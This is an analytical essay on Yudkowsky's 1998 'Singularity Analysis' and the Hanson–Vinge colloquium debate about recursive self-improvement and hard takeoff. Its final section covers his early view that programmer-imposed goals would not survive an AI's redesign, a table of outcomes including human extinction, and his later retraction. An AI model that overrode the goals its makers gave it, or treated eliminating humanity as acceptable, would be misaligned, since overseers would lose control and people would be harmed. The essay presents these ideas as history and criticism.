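# Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Singularity Analysis: A Series of Educated Guesses" (1998)

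## Vinge's singularity and the objections raised in 1998

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Singularity Analysis* (1998) is a web essay about what would happen if a computer program could understand and rewrite its own code. Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, put it online on 7 September 1998, during an email debate about an idea of Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist. Vinge held that people would soon create minds more intelligent than their own, and that events would then move too fast and too strangely for anyone to foresee. Yudkowsky agreed and tried to work out how this would happen. He guessed that a self-rewriting program would improve for a while, stall, and then jump far past human intelligence. Several others in the debate expected progress to speed up without such a jump.

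### Good's explosion and Vinge's dates

The core of the idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this runaway sequence an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine before the twentieth century ended.

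The argument has a gap. Even if a machine can design a better successor, the successor may not be much better, and designing it may take a long time. If each step is smaller and slower than the one before, progress dwindles. Most of the 1998 debate was about this gap, whether or not the debaters put it that way.

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quoted Good's passage and gave new dates, saying he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four ways this could happen. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, people might merge closely enough with their machines to count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. Vinge used "singularity" to mean the creation of greater-than-human intelligence by any of these routes, after which events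 become much harder for people to understand or predict. He borrowed the term from physics and mathematics, where a smooth, simple model fails at a singularity, and he later stressed that he did not expect anything to become infinite.

Vinge argued by analogy that the singularity would happen fast. Natural selection solves problems by letting animals live or die, so the world has to act as its own simulator. Humans can run the simulation in their heads and often solve a problem thousands of times faster. Machines that run simulations faster than a brain should outpace us by a similar margin, and they could use their speed to build still more intelligent machines. The change might come "in the blink of an eye". But an analogy with two earlier cases doesn't give a rate, and Vinge wrote of what would follow a month or a day after the event, "I have only analogies to point to".

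He also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. Speed alone may never produce the strong kind, just as a dog's mind running for a thousand years might yield no human insight. The later term "superintelligence", meaning a mind far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work, is closer to strong superhumanity.

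### The colloquium

The economist Robin Hanson, then at Berkeley, thought that conversations about the singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly. He writes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's writings, and 13 did. His *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (1998) set a limit of 1,500 words. The invitees included Good, who did not contribute. Vinge answered the comments, and from 6 to 20 September 1998 anyone could join the argument on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped that technology would lift human limits. Some of the comments reappeared in *A Critical Discussion*, which was published in an anthology fifteen years later.

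The philosopher Nick Bostrom complained in his comment that "the singularity" could mean at least three different things: extremely fast progress, the arrival of superintelligence, or a future that nobody can predict. This left it unclear whether there was a singularity if the first two came true and the third did not. Vinge answered in a message of 16 September by reducing his claim to two points. The first was that superhuman intelligence looks like a plausible eventuality if technical progress continues for another few years. The second was that, if it exists, progress will take forms "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He left out speed, which he had already called a plausible side effect.

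In Vinge's list of scenarios, either no singularity happens (or nobody recognises it), or there is a hard or soft takeoff. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, hard if it is sudden and soft if it is gradual. Vinge ranked the outcomes by likelihood, though he called the exercise foolish. He put a very hard takeoff first and no singularity second, the latter because programmers never learn to manage complexity. For that case he offered a mock law that the best software anyone can write improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power, so a millionfold gain in hardware would bring only a modest gain in what programs can do. He hoped for a soft takeoff because it would be much safer.

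Hanson had wanted a specific thesis to test, but he gave up the same day, writing "O.K. Uncle." As far as he could tell, Vinge meant only that big changes would come with superhumans, and would not defend his dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast. That is a bit harsh on Vinge, who had given an analogy as his reason, but Hanson was right that those opinions lacked a fuller defense.

### More's surge

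Max More, a philosopher and one of the thirteen commenters, had no doubt that human-level AI would arrive. But he doubted that superintelligence would follow at once, or that it would remake the world in days or weeks.

More granted that a human-level AI could easily reach weak superhumanity by running faster. But it would still have to conduct experiments and wait for the results, and it would still need slower minds to cooperate with it. It would also have a human's limited imagination and trouble with long chains of reasoning. More added that the world already contains a great many human-level minds, some of them cognitive scientists, and that they have not made themselves smarter. A single AI might outpace a single researcher, but a community of researchers can divide the work. He thought faster thinking would not matter much without better ideas about intelligence. Alexander Chislenko,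 another commenter, argued similarly that if we can model a small insect's intelligence today, a million times more memory and speed will give us "a lot of very fast insects".

More thought that superintelligences would find the next step in improving intelligence easier than we find ours. But he saw no reason for the first big step to be quick, and suggested that enormous improvements might take years, decades or even centuries.

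He also doubted that a superintelligence could change the world quickly, even if it appeared overnight, and expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". A superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, and would mostly have to work at their pace. He noted that businesses had used computers for decades, but productivity had seemed to improve only in the last few years, as firms reorganised around the machines.

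The failure of cognitive scientists to upgrade themselves is weak evidence about software, since no scientist can open her own brain, edit it and run the new version. Yudkowsky's reply starts from a similar point, that an AI with human abilities would also have a computer's abilities. The argument from money and institutions is stronger, but More wrote that physical change will take time unless full-blown nanotechnology and robotics arrive before superintelligence. Yudkowsky believed that molecular-scale manufacturing would follow quickly once AI was smart enough, though he admitted that he had only a good amateur's grasp of the subject and was relying on the nanotechnologist Eric Drexler.

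### Hanson's growth problem

Hanson's own comment addressed the gap in Good's argument. He wrote that some people imagine an engineer that repeatedly makes itself 1% smarter. They assume that its productivity is proportional to its intelligence and that each improvement is equally hard. Each round then takes about 1% less time than the last. If the first takes a month, the infinite series of rounds takes 101 months, so intelligence reaches infinity in a little over eight years.

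The argument depends on the job staying equally hard. If each round is 1% harder than the last, the engineer's gains only just keep pace, so every round takes a month and growth compounds at a steady rate. If the difficulty rises faster, progress slows. Hanson thought difficulty usually does rise, because people make the easy improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable concepts early, so the payoff from further schooling eventually falls. Factory workers get better with practice, but more and more slowly.

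He also gave larger examples. Average IQ scores rose greatly over the twentieth century, but steadily, with no sign that smarter generations sped up the rise. Computer tools had made engineers much more capable for decades without accelerating Moore's law, the doubling of computing power every couple of years. He wrote, "While engineers got smarter, their design tasks got harder."

As an economist, he also argued that if thinking becomes cheaper, because minds are smarter or their clocks run faster, the cost of some kinds of production falls and world output jumps once, but this does not make output grow faster from then on. He accepted that a bigger economy may grow at a higher rate, but this feedback had been operating for thousands of years, so it gave no reason to expect more than a continuation of the historical acceleration.

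Hanson's examples show that making the designers somewhat better need not set off an explosion. In every case, though, the designers had ordinary human brains, and the tools sped up only part of their work. Moore's law might also have slowed down without the better tools. The examples put the burden of proof on anyone who expects the loop to run away, as Hanson intended, but none of them includes a designer that redesigns itself.

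During the open debate, *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* (Hanson, 1998) argued that most thoughtful people would accept superhuman AI, and a world hard for us to imagine, within a billion years, but that Vinge had compressed this into a few years. Hanson also argued that history does not fit the idea that faster processors mean faster progress. Progress sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and it barely sped up over the last century while processors became enormously faster. Hal Finney, a regular on the list, replied that computers might still be too small a share of the world's total thinking power to matter, and would dominate it within decades. Hanson answered that even then, if computing power kept growing at its present rate, the economy might double every two years. That would be extremely fast by ordinary standards, but he was not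 sure it was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

### The series that ends after four years

Yudkowsky had already published one argument for an explosion, and on 18 September Hanson called it the closest thing to a coherent one he had seen. It came from "Staring Into The Singularity", a page that Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*, had announced to the same circle two years before. Human researchers double the speed of computers about every two years. Now let human-equivalent computers do the research. They take two years over the first doubling. Then they run twice as fast, so their next two years of work take one calendar year, and the doubling after that takes six months. The times add up as

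2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

and at the end of the fourth year computing power is infinite. This is Hanson's engineer again, with a doubling in place of the 1%. Yudkowsky called the projection pessimistic, since it counted only speed and left out any improvement in the quality of thought.

Hanson asked what the doubling time was supposed to depend on. If it depended on the thinking power of all humanity, hardware should have improved as the population grew, but for most of history it did not, and the population had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in the doubling time. If it depended on the effort going into hardware research, doubling the number of researchers next year should halve the doubling time, and he did not think anyone expected that. He also argued that many more researchers in 1700 would not have got very far with computers. Damien Sullivan, another commenter, objected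 to Yudkowsky's description of past progress as the work of "constant, unenhanced minds", because engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next. This feedback had so far produced only exponential growth, and Sullivan saw no reason for that growth to become explosive.

Yudkowsky replied the same day that he had meant the scenario as an illustration and an introduction to positive feedback, and that it was not plausible as a forecast. He saw no justification for assuming an endless run of doublings, or that AIs would have exactly human abilities and a human doubling time. He still held that once technology can raise intelligence, the rate of progress depends on how far progress has already gone, and he thought this kind of feedback tends to run to extremes.

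That concession weakens his argument more than he seems to have noticed. Compound interest is positive feedback too, and it never becomes infinite in finite time. To get an explosion, he needed some reason why the gains would outpace the rising difficulty. For that, he pointed Hanson to passages from the new essay that he had been posting to the list since 7 September.

### The essay

That evening Yudkowsky first announced a much longer work, a design document of 210 kilobytes that was about half finished. In *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI (temp)*, Yudkowsky (1998) credited More with provoking it. He had set out to list every principle that would affect how an AI improves itself, and at about three in the morning he realised that the list needed its own page. He announced the essay, which was around 65 kilobytes, about an hour after the design document. In *SITE: Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky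 (1998) described it as a few conclusions drawn from the longer work.

Both texts are about what Yudkowsky called a seed AI. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) defined it as a program "initially dumber than human" that can redesign itself to become more intelligent, then use the added intelligence to redesign itself again, a process generally called recursive self-improvement. Good started with a machine already far more intelligent than humans, while Yudkowsky thought the process could start with one well below human intelligence.

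The essay has four parts, and for three of them Yudkowsky listed the people he was answering:

- The opening part, against More and Hanson, asks whether human-level AI leads to superhuman AI.
- "Zone Barriers", a reply to Vinge and the physicist Michael Nielsen, collects reasons why superintelligences might leave the human world alone.
- "Superintelligent Motivations" is about what such minds would want. It mostly summarises the design document and prepares the ground for the last part.
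- The last part defends the claim that people could not understand the singularity, which Sullivan, Bostrom, Hanson, More and Nielsen had all disputed in some form.

Two minutes after the announcement, Yudkowsky posted extracts from the opening part. He wrote in *Human AI to superhuman (Re: Max More)* (1998) that More's doubt about the step beyond human level was "the best objection raised", because it was a question about AI and cognitive science and so had an answer.

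Yudkowsky warned readers that the essay alone might not persuade them. They could follow it by taking some summarised claims on trust, but the reasons for those claims were in "Coding a Transhuman AI", a half-finished design for a program that nobody had built. A mirror copy of the essay lacks some headings, quotations and links, including some lists of the sections of the longer work that Yudkowsky tells readers to consult. Hanson was wary of accepting Yudkowsky's analysis in place of the argument Vinge had not made. *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* (Yudkowsky, 1998), dated 11 September, quotes an exchange in which Hanson objected that the analysis rested on unusual assumptions. Yudkowsky answered that Vinge was busy, and that a coherent analysis counted no matter who supplied it. A week later, in *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, Hanson (1998) was still asking why, if so many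 technologists believed in a sudden singularity, he could find no coherent analysis of it that had been through editorial review.

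## The essay's argument for a sudden jump past human intelligence

Early in the essay, Yudkowsky describes a self-rewriting program by three properties. Power is the raw computing capacity available to it. Efficiency is how much intelligence its code gets from a given amount of power. Intelligence is what the two produce together, and here he cares most about the ability to write programs.

### Intelligence, efficiency and power

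A more intelligent program can write better code for itself, which makes it more efficient. On the same hardware, a more efficient program is more intelligent, so it can improve its code again. Yudkowsky wanted to know whether this loop continues or gradually stops.

Yudkowsky held computing power fixed at first because a program early in the process can do little to increase it. Hardware takes months to improve, and even a program that took over the entire Internet would have a limited amount of power. Power rises sharply only when the program is intelligent enough to advance technology itself, for example by designing better circuits or helping with molecular manufacturing. Until then, it has to improve by changing its own code.

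Yudkowsky gave no numbers, but a made-up case shows how such a loop behaves. Suppose the first improvement adds 10 units of intelligence, and each later gain is a fixed multiple of the one before. If the multiple is 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total approaches 20. If it is 0.9, the total approaches 100. If it is 1.1, the total grows without limit and reaches about 573 after 20 rounds.

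With a multiple of 0.5 or 0.9, the program reaches what Yudkowsky calls a bottleneck, where extra intelligence yields too little extra efficiency to keep improvement going. He calls the level where improvement sustains itself the Transcend Point. There, each gain in intelligence produces another that is at least as large, or large enough for the process to continue.

A real program would not keep the same multiple for long. It might improve quickly for a while, stall, and improve again after someone adds hardware or a new idea. The example also doesn't specify how long each round takes. Twenty rounds could take an afternoon or a century, so a self-sustaining loop is not necessarily fast.

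Yudkowsky thought the Transcend Point almost certainly requires some minimum of power. A superintelligence might write a program that could take off on a Mac Plus, a home computer of the 1980s, but he doubted that any human or seed AI could. He wrote that the amount of power might matter as much as all the complexities of design, and that the right limit on power could create a bottleneck almost anywhere. A stalled program might get past a bottleneck by searching ten times more widely at a tenth of the speed, but this might not work if the obstacle lay deep in its design.

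Yudkowsky expected the Transcend Point to be followed by a "Singularity Point", where the program's gains in intelligence also start to increase its power. He left open whether the process would then continue forever, become infinite in finite time, or die out at a level unimaginably far above us.

### Why he expected a stall at architecture

Yudkowsky guessed that the last major bottleneck would come when the program had to understand its own architecture, meaning the design of its parts and how they work together. Without this understanding, a program can speed up its existing code, including the code that does the speeding up, but the gains soon run out, since an optimizing compiler run on itself does not improve forever. A program that understands architecture can give itself new abilities or design a better AI outright.

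Yudkowsky's historical evidence was EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. Lenat had earlier built AM, which explored a subject using heuristics, rules of thumb for picking promising topics and experiments. Lenat and Brown explain in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that AM apparently reached its limit because it could not discover powerful new heuristics for the new fields it opened up. In *EURISKO*, Lenat presented a successor that could also learn heuristics. Yudkowsky thought that EURISKO had stalled too, because it could not program new domains for itself. This is some support for a bottleneck at that stage, but it is not evidence about what lies beyond it. Yudkowsky acknowledged this limit, attaching "no great force" to the claim that this would be the last bottleneck.

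Yudkowsky argued that a program would not get stuck at human level, because a computer given all the abilities of a human mind would still have a computer's speed and accuracy. He imagined combining the chess champion Garry Kasparov with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that had beaten him the year before. This Kasparov could wonder how to get his queen to a certain square and know the answer a fraction of a second later, after checking a million moves. With closer integration, he might consider a dozen likely positions five moves ahead.

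An AI could have a similar advantage in programming. People have a visual cortex, so they can see that a knife has an edge without working it out. They have nothing like it for code and must read it line by line. Yudkowsky proposed a "codic cortex" that would perceive code directly. Yudkowsky (2000) later explained in *What is a codic cortex?* that it would notice features of code, such as a missing error check, rather than write the code. It could work by running each line on a hundred typical inputs and a thousand random ones to get a picture of what the line does. The rest of the mind would form concepts about programs and then design them.

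If that is right, an AI with every human ability would be a much better programmer than the people who built it. The bottleneck should therefore come earlier, while the AI still lacks some human abilities, and the AI should pass human level quickly once it gets through. The argument's weak point is the "combining". Deep Blue and Kasparov play chess so differently that joining them would itself be a hard design problem, and nobody had built a codic cortex.

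### The answer to More

Yudkowsky gave a better argument for More's doubts than More did. Nearly all humans have about the same level of intelligence. This could be a coincidence, but it could also reflect a universal bottleneck, in which case AIs might well stop at "the same place as all the other sentients". He admitted that this argument made More's hypothesis begin to sound almost inevitable.

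Yudkowsky replied that human intelligence has never improved itself. Evolution produced genes, the genes produce a process that wires the brain, and the brain does not control its own wiring. Thinking well does not give a person better circuits. The human level may therefore be where that wiring process stalls, but we can't infer from it where a mind that redesigns itself would stall. In an email the next day, Yudkowsky described humans as B optimizing A and a seed AI as C optimizing C.

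This is a good reply to the claim that human level is a natural ceiling, but it shows only that we have no example of self-redesign to learn from, not that the ceiling for it is higher. As a positive reason to expect a higher ceiling, Yudkowsky argued that human intelligence is easy to enhance by giving a mental ability more neurons. He said brains have stopped growing because the evolutionary benefit of extra neurons doesn't justify the energy they use. But his evidence that extra neurons enhance an ability was something he had personally witnessed, and he acknowledged that the claim was difficult to prove without further experiments.

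Yudkowsky writes several times that More could be right. In one scenario, human programmers write more efficient code than the brain's wiring process does. They might then get human-equivalent ability from a tenth of the brain's computing power, by joining an incomplete human mind to a computer's strengths. Such a program would have no spare power to grow into, and it might never become more efficient than its makers made it. It could stay at human level for years, through two or three doublings of hardware.

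In the opposite scenario, the first seed AI is so inefficient that it needs a hundred times the computing power of a human brain. It runs very slowly, but if it ever becomes as efficient as the brain, it will need only 1% of its hardware to match its old level of intelligence and can use the other 99% to become more intelligent.

Yudkowsky thought the stall could last ten years at most, but he did not derive that figure. With a doubling every eighteen months, computing power would increase roughly a hundredfold in ten years, so he was in effect assuming that this increase would be enough to end the stall.

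Yudkowsky was much less careful elsewhere. In his comment for the colloquium, he wrote that the whole process could take "a fraction of a second", starting from a program far less intelligent than a human. In an email of 18 September, he said that with a computer as powerful as a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he thought he could have a superhuman AI running within five years. He expected the singularity between one hour and one year later. On 17 September, he called a slow, humanly understandable transition "both impossible and unimaginative", although an essay he had published ten days earlier allowed for a ten-year stall at human level.

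### Large insights, small insights and Cyc

On 8 September, Hanson asked Yudkowsky what he was basing his conclusions on if he ruled out comparisons with human intelligence. Hanson thought the record of growing human ability was highly relevant because it showed that whole economies improve together and that most growth comes from many small improvements.

Yudkowsky answered, "I designed the thing and this is how I think it will work". He also argued that AI research itself had moved by breakthroughs and bottlenecks, with a few big wins "in a vast wasteland of useless failures". Among the wins he listed neural networks, EURISKO, and Copycat, a program that makes analogies.

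Hanson pointed out that this was an analogy too, and proposed a test. He argued that if half a dozen big insights account for most progress in AI, someone could write them on one page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anybody else. He considered that plainly false, and concluded that the small insights that take years to pick up must matter a great deal. Yudkowsky responded to the test by writing a sentence for each of five programs or ideas. He added that the central insight of general relativity fits into two sentences but takes years to understand.

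I would not count this as a win for either of them, but it helps Hanson more.

 If an insight takes years to understand, then the years of work set the pace, however short the sentence.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what Lenat's career showed. After EURISKO, Lenat concluded that researchers had already found most of the large insights, and he began Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by entering an enormous number of small pieces of knowledge. Hanson asked how anyone could read Lenat on Cyc and miss the lesson. Yudkowsky answered that "Lenat's wrong" and that Cyc had failed all its major goals. But Cyc's troubles show at most that one way of collecting small pieces did not work, which is not evidence that a few large insights would do better.

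Hanson argued that past breakthroughs had raised growth rates without causing sudden jumps in level. The arrival of the Cro-Magnons, early modern humans in Europe, did not multiply the population a hundredfold within a few years. Yudkowsky replied that evolution had made people more intelligent, and their intelligence had made culture grow but had not sped up evolution, so the loop never closed. Hanson thought culture was a closed loop, since people change themselves by choosing what to teach their children.

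A week later Hanson listed a dozen or so growth processes, from the biosphere to scientific progress and computer hardware, and asked which of them Yudkowsky would accept as relevant. Yudkowsky accepted none, and said his theory could so far disprove other people's forecasts but not prove his own. That position is fair for a critic but awkward for Yudkowsky, because he also expected a particular outcome and had himself appealed to Cro-Magnons and the printing press.

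### Hanson's equations

On 24 September Yudkowsky restated the model, now using "optimization" for efficiency. Hanson translated it into rates of change. Let P be power, O optimization and I intelligence, and let a prime mark the rate at which each one changes. An AI that spends all its time on one of them gets

P′ = A(P, O, I), or O′ = B(P, O, I), or I′ = C(P, O, I).

The functions A, B and C give the speed of improvement at the AI's present level, and an AI that divides its time gets a share of each. This differs a little from the essay, where power and efficiency determine intelligence, because here the AI can also raise its intelligence directly by adding new abilities.

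Yudkowsky answered "Exactly", with one reservation about A. A dim AI might be able to design a chip, but only a worse one than people already have, so its chip-design ability would not yet count as a rate of improvement. He kept Hanson's notation but set A to zero, which holds power constant. The AI would raise I as far as it could, then O, and then try I again. When it could raise neither, it would have reached a bottleneck.

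Yudkowsky expected the gains to add up to a finite total. For an AI running at 10¹³ operations a second, with human-level optimization and an understanding of architecture, he thought the total would be large enough for it to invent fast infrastructure, technology that could rapidly build huge amounts of computing power. He could not get this answer from the equations alone, because he had to supply B and C himself, based on his picture of the design.

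### Is the curve either flat or sharp?

Hanson had asked for a reason to think a breakthrough was plausible and not just possible. In the same reply, Yudkowsky gave a general argument that for any reasonable function f, the equation y′ = f(y) produces a curve that is "either flat or sharp", meaning that the gains either peter out or sustain themselves.

The equation is a simple model of a mind improving itself, because the speed of improvement depends on the level already reached. Three versions, each starting from y = 1 at time 0, are enough to test the claim.

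| Equation | Solution | Result |
|---|---|---|
| y′ = y² | y = 1/(1 − t) | infinite at t = 1 |
| y′ = y | y = eᵗ | exponential, about 22,000 at t = 10 |
| y′ = y^(1/2) | y = (1 + t/2)² | 36 at t = 10 |

The square-root curve is neither flat nor sharp. Every gain makes further gains come faster, and y grows without limit, but its percentage growth rate falls from 100% to about 17% per unit of time by t = 10. The function is reasonable. It describes a mind that gets better at improving itself while the improvements get harder to find, which is what Hanson expected. So the claim is not true of all such equations.

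Hanson made the same point in terms of the shape of C. Growth is slower than exponential if C bends downward as intelligence rises, and faster than exponential if it bends upward, though even then it may be very slow for a long time. He asked why a strong upward bend was more realistic.

Yudkowsky had suggested a model in which the rate of progress rises exponentially with the level of technology. Hanson replied that even in this model, technology could take centuries to become infinite, depending on the constants. For example, if technology T starts at zero and T′ = 0.05 × e^(0.05T), with time in years, T becomes infinite only after 400 years. Yudkowsky agreed that his model was worthless as an argument, and wrote that no simple equation for growth rates had real value.

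Yudkowsky had been saying something similar for weeks. On 10 September, he wrote a self-improvement equation of the form y′ = P(y), then said he would bet all his worldly possessions that the AI would not follow it. He used the equation only to show why other people's analogies failed, and projected the outcome from his model of the seed AI. On 18 September, he refused to draw a graph of power against intelligence because it would make his rough models look more precise than they were. This was honest, but it means the case for a jump depends on the seed AI's untested design.

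### New ideas for a new mind

Yudkowsky's better arguments don't rely on equations. On 25 September, he wrote that a program can't use the same trick over and over, just as someone can't keep compressing a file until it is one byte long. A small gain is therefore likely to lead to no further gains, but a big gain frees enough power for the program to redesign itself, which is likely to bring another big gain.

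Yudkowsky also argued that computers and brains work at such different rates that a program's improvement could take seconds or millennia, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if it looked slow and steady on a human timescale. This argument has some force for a program working alone, but much less for one that has to wait for people, experiments or new hardware, because they would then set the pace. He partly allowed for this, noting that human programmers might only be able to work on things that happen at their own speed.

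Hanson responded by turning his earlier point about rising difficulty into a simple model. Suppose the AI has a list of ideas for improving itself, and each one either fails or makes it 10% better. As it improves, it can test and carry out each idea faster. But it tries the most promising ideas first, so each new success takes more failed attempts, and therefore more work, than the last. Hanson asked why the AI's abilities should grow faster than the problems get harder.

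Yudkowsky welcomed this argument and agreed that it held for a mind at one level of intelligence. But he compared the AI to someone climbing a ladder whose arms grow longer with each rung. The climber may go all the way up, but if it can't reach the next rung after the first few tries, many more tries won't help, and someone has to give it a boost. He expected any one version of the AI either to use up its potential within hours or to get bogged down for centuries.

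The ladder makes a sudden jump look natural because its rungs are far apart. With many small rungs, each within reach but a little more tiring than the last, the climber goes up steadily, which is the square-root curve again. The dispute over large and small insights was about how far apart the rungs are.

Hanson thought his list applied just as well to changes of architecture, since programmers also try the best of those first. Yudkowsky answered that he meant the changes an AI makes to itself. Each time its intelligence jumps, it can write a new list, and if it can't, it has hit a bottleneck. (He sent this reply, and the one about flat and sharp curves, only to Hanson at first, and forwarded both to the mailing list on 1 October.) On 28 September Hanson granted that the AI could add to its list and rank it afresh. But he said people could do the same in many familiar kinds of growth, and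 that growth there had rarely become faster than exponential, though the potential was always there. He asked again for an argument that this case would be different.

### What the conclusion needs

Yudkowsky wrote on 17 September that arguments for a singularity usually need only some of the assumptions he listed. That is true of the singularity in general, which might come through brain surgery or faster copies of human minds. The sudden jump in the essay needs all of the following:

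- People can build a seed AI that comes to understand its own architecture while it is still below human level in other ways.
- Much greater intelligence than ours is possible, and a program can reach it by changing its own code.
- After the architecture bottleneck, each gain leads to another large enough to keep the process going, all the way through the human range and well beyond. Hanson kept asking for a reason to believe this.
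- The available hardware has enough room for that climb, since power stays fixed until the AI can improve it.
- Each round of improvement is fast, so the AI doesn't have to spend months waiting for experiments, people or new machines.
- The climb ends at a level where the AI can invent fast infrastructure, and such technology is physically possible.

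## What superintelligence would want and whether people could understand it

A mind that could invent fast infrastructure could also take the Earth apart for materials. Whether it would do so depends on its goals, and in 1998 Yudkowsky thought programmers could not keep those goals fixed for long. He believed that moral questions have true answers, and that a superintelligence would find and act on them. He gave up this view a few years later.

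### Goals that survive redesign

Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to start with "interim" goals. Nobody could tell it what the ultimate good was, so it would pursue greater intelligence as the best way to find out. Once it found the answer, at some unknown point, it would act on an "External" goal, one that is valid regardless of what anyone wants. He had no idea what that goal would be, though he thought the felt quality of pleasure was the most plausible candidate.

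There might be no such goal. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (Yudkowsky, 2008) reconstructs how he dealt with that possibility. Let p be the chance that life has a meaning, and V the value of some action if it does. If life has no meaning, every action is worth zero, so the action's expected value is

p × V + (1 − p) × 0 = p × V.

The second term is the same for every action, so it never affects which one is best. Yudkowsky concluded that we should always act as if life has a meaning, and build a superintelligence to discover it.

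Yudkowsky argued that programmed goals would be unstable, because an AI that keeps rewriting itself has to carry its goals through one new architecture after another. He thought a rational goal, meaning one with good reasons behind it, would last because the AI could work it out again. A goal imposed by a programmer would have no justification beyond itself, so if it faded out at any stage, it would not come back. He gave an 85% chance that there is a point past which rational goals are certain to prevail, at least in seed AIs that humans could design. Even without such a point, he thought they would almost certainly prevail. As a precedent, he noted that slightly more intelligent humans have long replaced the goals evolution gave them with their own.

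In his comment for the colloquium, Yudkowsky also argued that imposed goals were unsafe. As an AI changes, the symbols in its goals can change meaning, so that in "serve humans" the word "humans" might come to include robots, or "serve" might come to mean "exterminate". If the AI's goals rested only on logic, an error like this would make them collapse and the AI would go inert. His rule for programmers was never to lie to an AI, and never to try to control it except with truthful logic. He had given a similar warning in December 1996, when he wrote that tampering with "Laws of Robotics" could backfire badly.

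Yudkowsky wrote that the ultimate good might involve breaking down all of humanity for spare atoms. He thought our fate depended on whether superintelligences need our atoms or have all the resources they want, whether they value us, and whether they would upgrade us by force.

| Need our atoms? | Value us? | Upgrade us by force? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | – | We die |
| Yes | Yes | – | We become superintelligences or stay human forever, whichever is more efficient |
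| – | Yes | Yes | We become superintelligences |
| – | Yes | No | We live in a simulated world until we grow up |
| No | No | – | We probably get all the computing capacity we want, or they leave us alone |

Yudkowsky saw excellent arguments on both sides of all three questions, and said the arguments changed every month. So by his own account, extinction was a real possibility, but he wanted to go ahead anyway. In the colloquium comment, he declared that his first allegiance was to the singularity and not to humanity, and that anyone the superintelligences killed would agree with their reasons if raised to their level. He admitted that if morality is arbitrary and comes from evolution, he "could be suicidally wrong".

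### Bostrom's park benches

Bostrom had rejected this picture in his own colloquium comment. He expected a superintelligence to have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake, and to keep its most fundamental values. He thought the idea that any sufficiently intelligent being will revolt and pursue something worthy was at most a law of human psychology, and a superintelligence need not have a human psychology. Its sole purpose could be to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible, though he found it implausible that somebody would choose to build such a superintelligence.

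Yudkowsky and Bostrom argued about this again in December. In an email, Yudkowsky (1998) quoted Bostrom as saying that some very intelligent humans are also very wicked, and that he saw no reason why this should become impossible above some threshold of intelligence. Yudkowsky thought Bostrom was being inconsistent, and asked why anyone should build in a particular set of values if a superintelligence can recognise good and bad. Bostrom (1998) replied that a superintelligence could work out what people mean by "good" and how they intend to apply it, but that its makers would still have to give it those values.

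The most important point here is Bostrom's distinction between knowing what is good and wanting to do it. There is some reason to think intelligence and morality are linked. Dung (2024), in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, notes that a smarter person should, other things being equal, be better at moral reasoning, and cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported Nazi Germany. But those scientists had ordinary human sympathies, so we can infer little from their record about a mind without them.

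Yudkowsky needed the much stronger claim that moral truths would motivate any mind that understood them. His argument about stability doesn't establish this. An AI comparing an imposed goal with a rational one needs a standard for choosing between them, and that standard comes from the goals it already has. If its goal is to make park benches, learning that nobody can justify benches from first principles gives it no reason to stop. A redesign might still change imposed goals by accident, but an accident is as likely to replace benches with something equally pointless as with the true good.

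### The retraction

Yudkowsky began to change his mind in 2000. In *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008), he recalls asking himself whether people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life is meaningless. If they do, outcomes still differ in value to them, so the second term in the calculation doesn't drop out. These people included Brian Atkins, who was paying for Yudkowsky's new research institute. Yudkowsky began working out a fallback morality that programmers could write into an AI. He meant it only as a patch for an unlikely case, but designing it made him think about how to specify a goal in a program.

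According to *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky's underlying mistake was to think of "should" as something that compels any mind that works it out, and to assume without argument that whatever compels every mind is also what people mean by "right".

He dates the final break to late 2002 in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008). *My Naturalistic Awakening* (Yudkowsky, 2008) traces it to a science-fiction story he was writing about a physical effect that forces certain outcomes. He now had three examples of something that steers the future into a narrow range of possibilities: human intelligence, natural selection and the device in his story. An AI that does this needs a model linking its actions to their outcomes and a utility function that scores those outcomes. If the programmers change the scoring, the AI will steer towards different outcomes, and nothing in the mechanism itself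 favours good ones.

Yudkowsky then realized that his old design, to the extent that it could have acted coherently, would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within its reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. That is a natural result of telling an AI to gather the means to a goal that it never finds. In 1998, he had thought such an AI would go inert if its reasoning failed.

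These accounts rely on memory, and Yudkowsky says he can't stand to read his old writing. But they match the essay on the main points, including the idea that the possibility of a meaningless universe can be ignored when deciding what to do.

On his website, Yudkowsky illustrates his later view with a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi would refuse it because he knows that he would then kill people, and he doesn't want that now. Similarly, a mind that can modify itself precisely will tend to keep its original motivations, because it judges each change by its present goals. Bostrom said something close to this in 1998, but without that reason.

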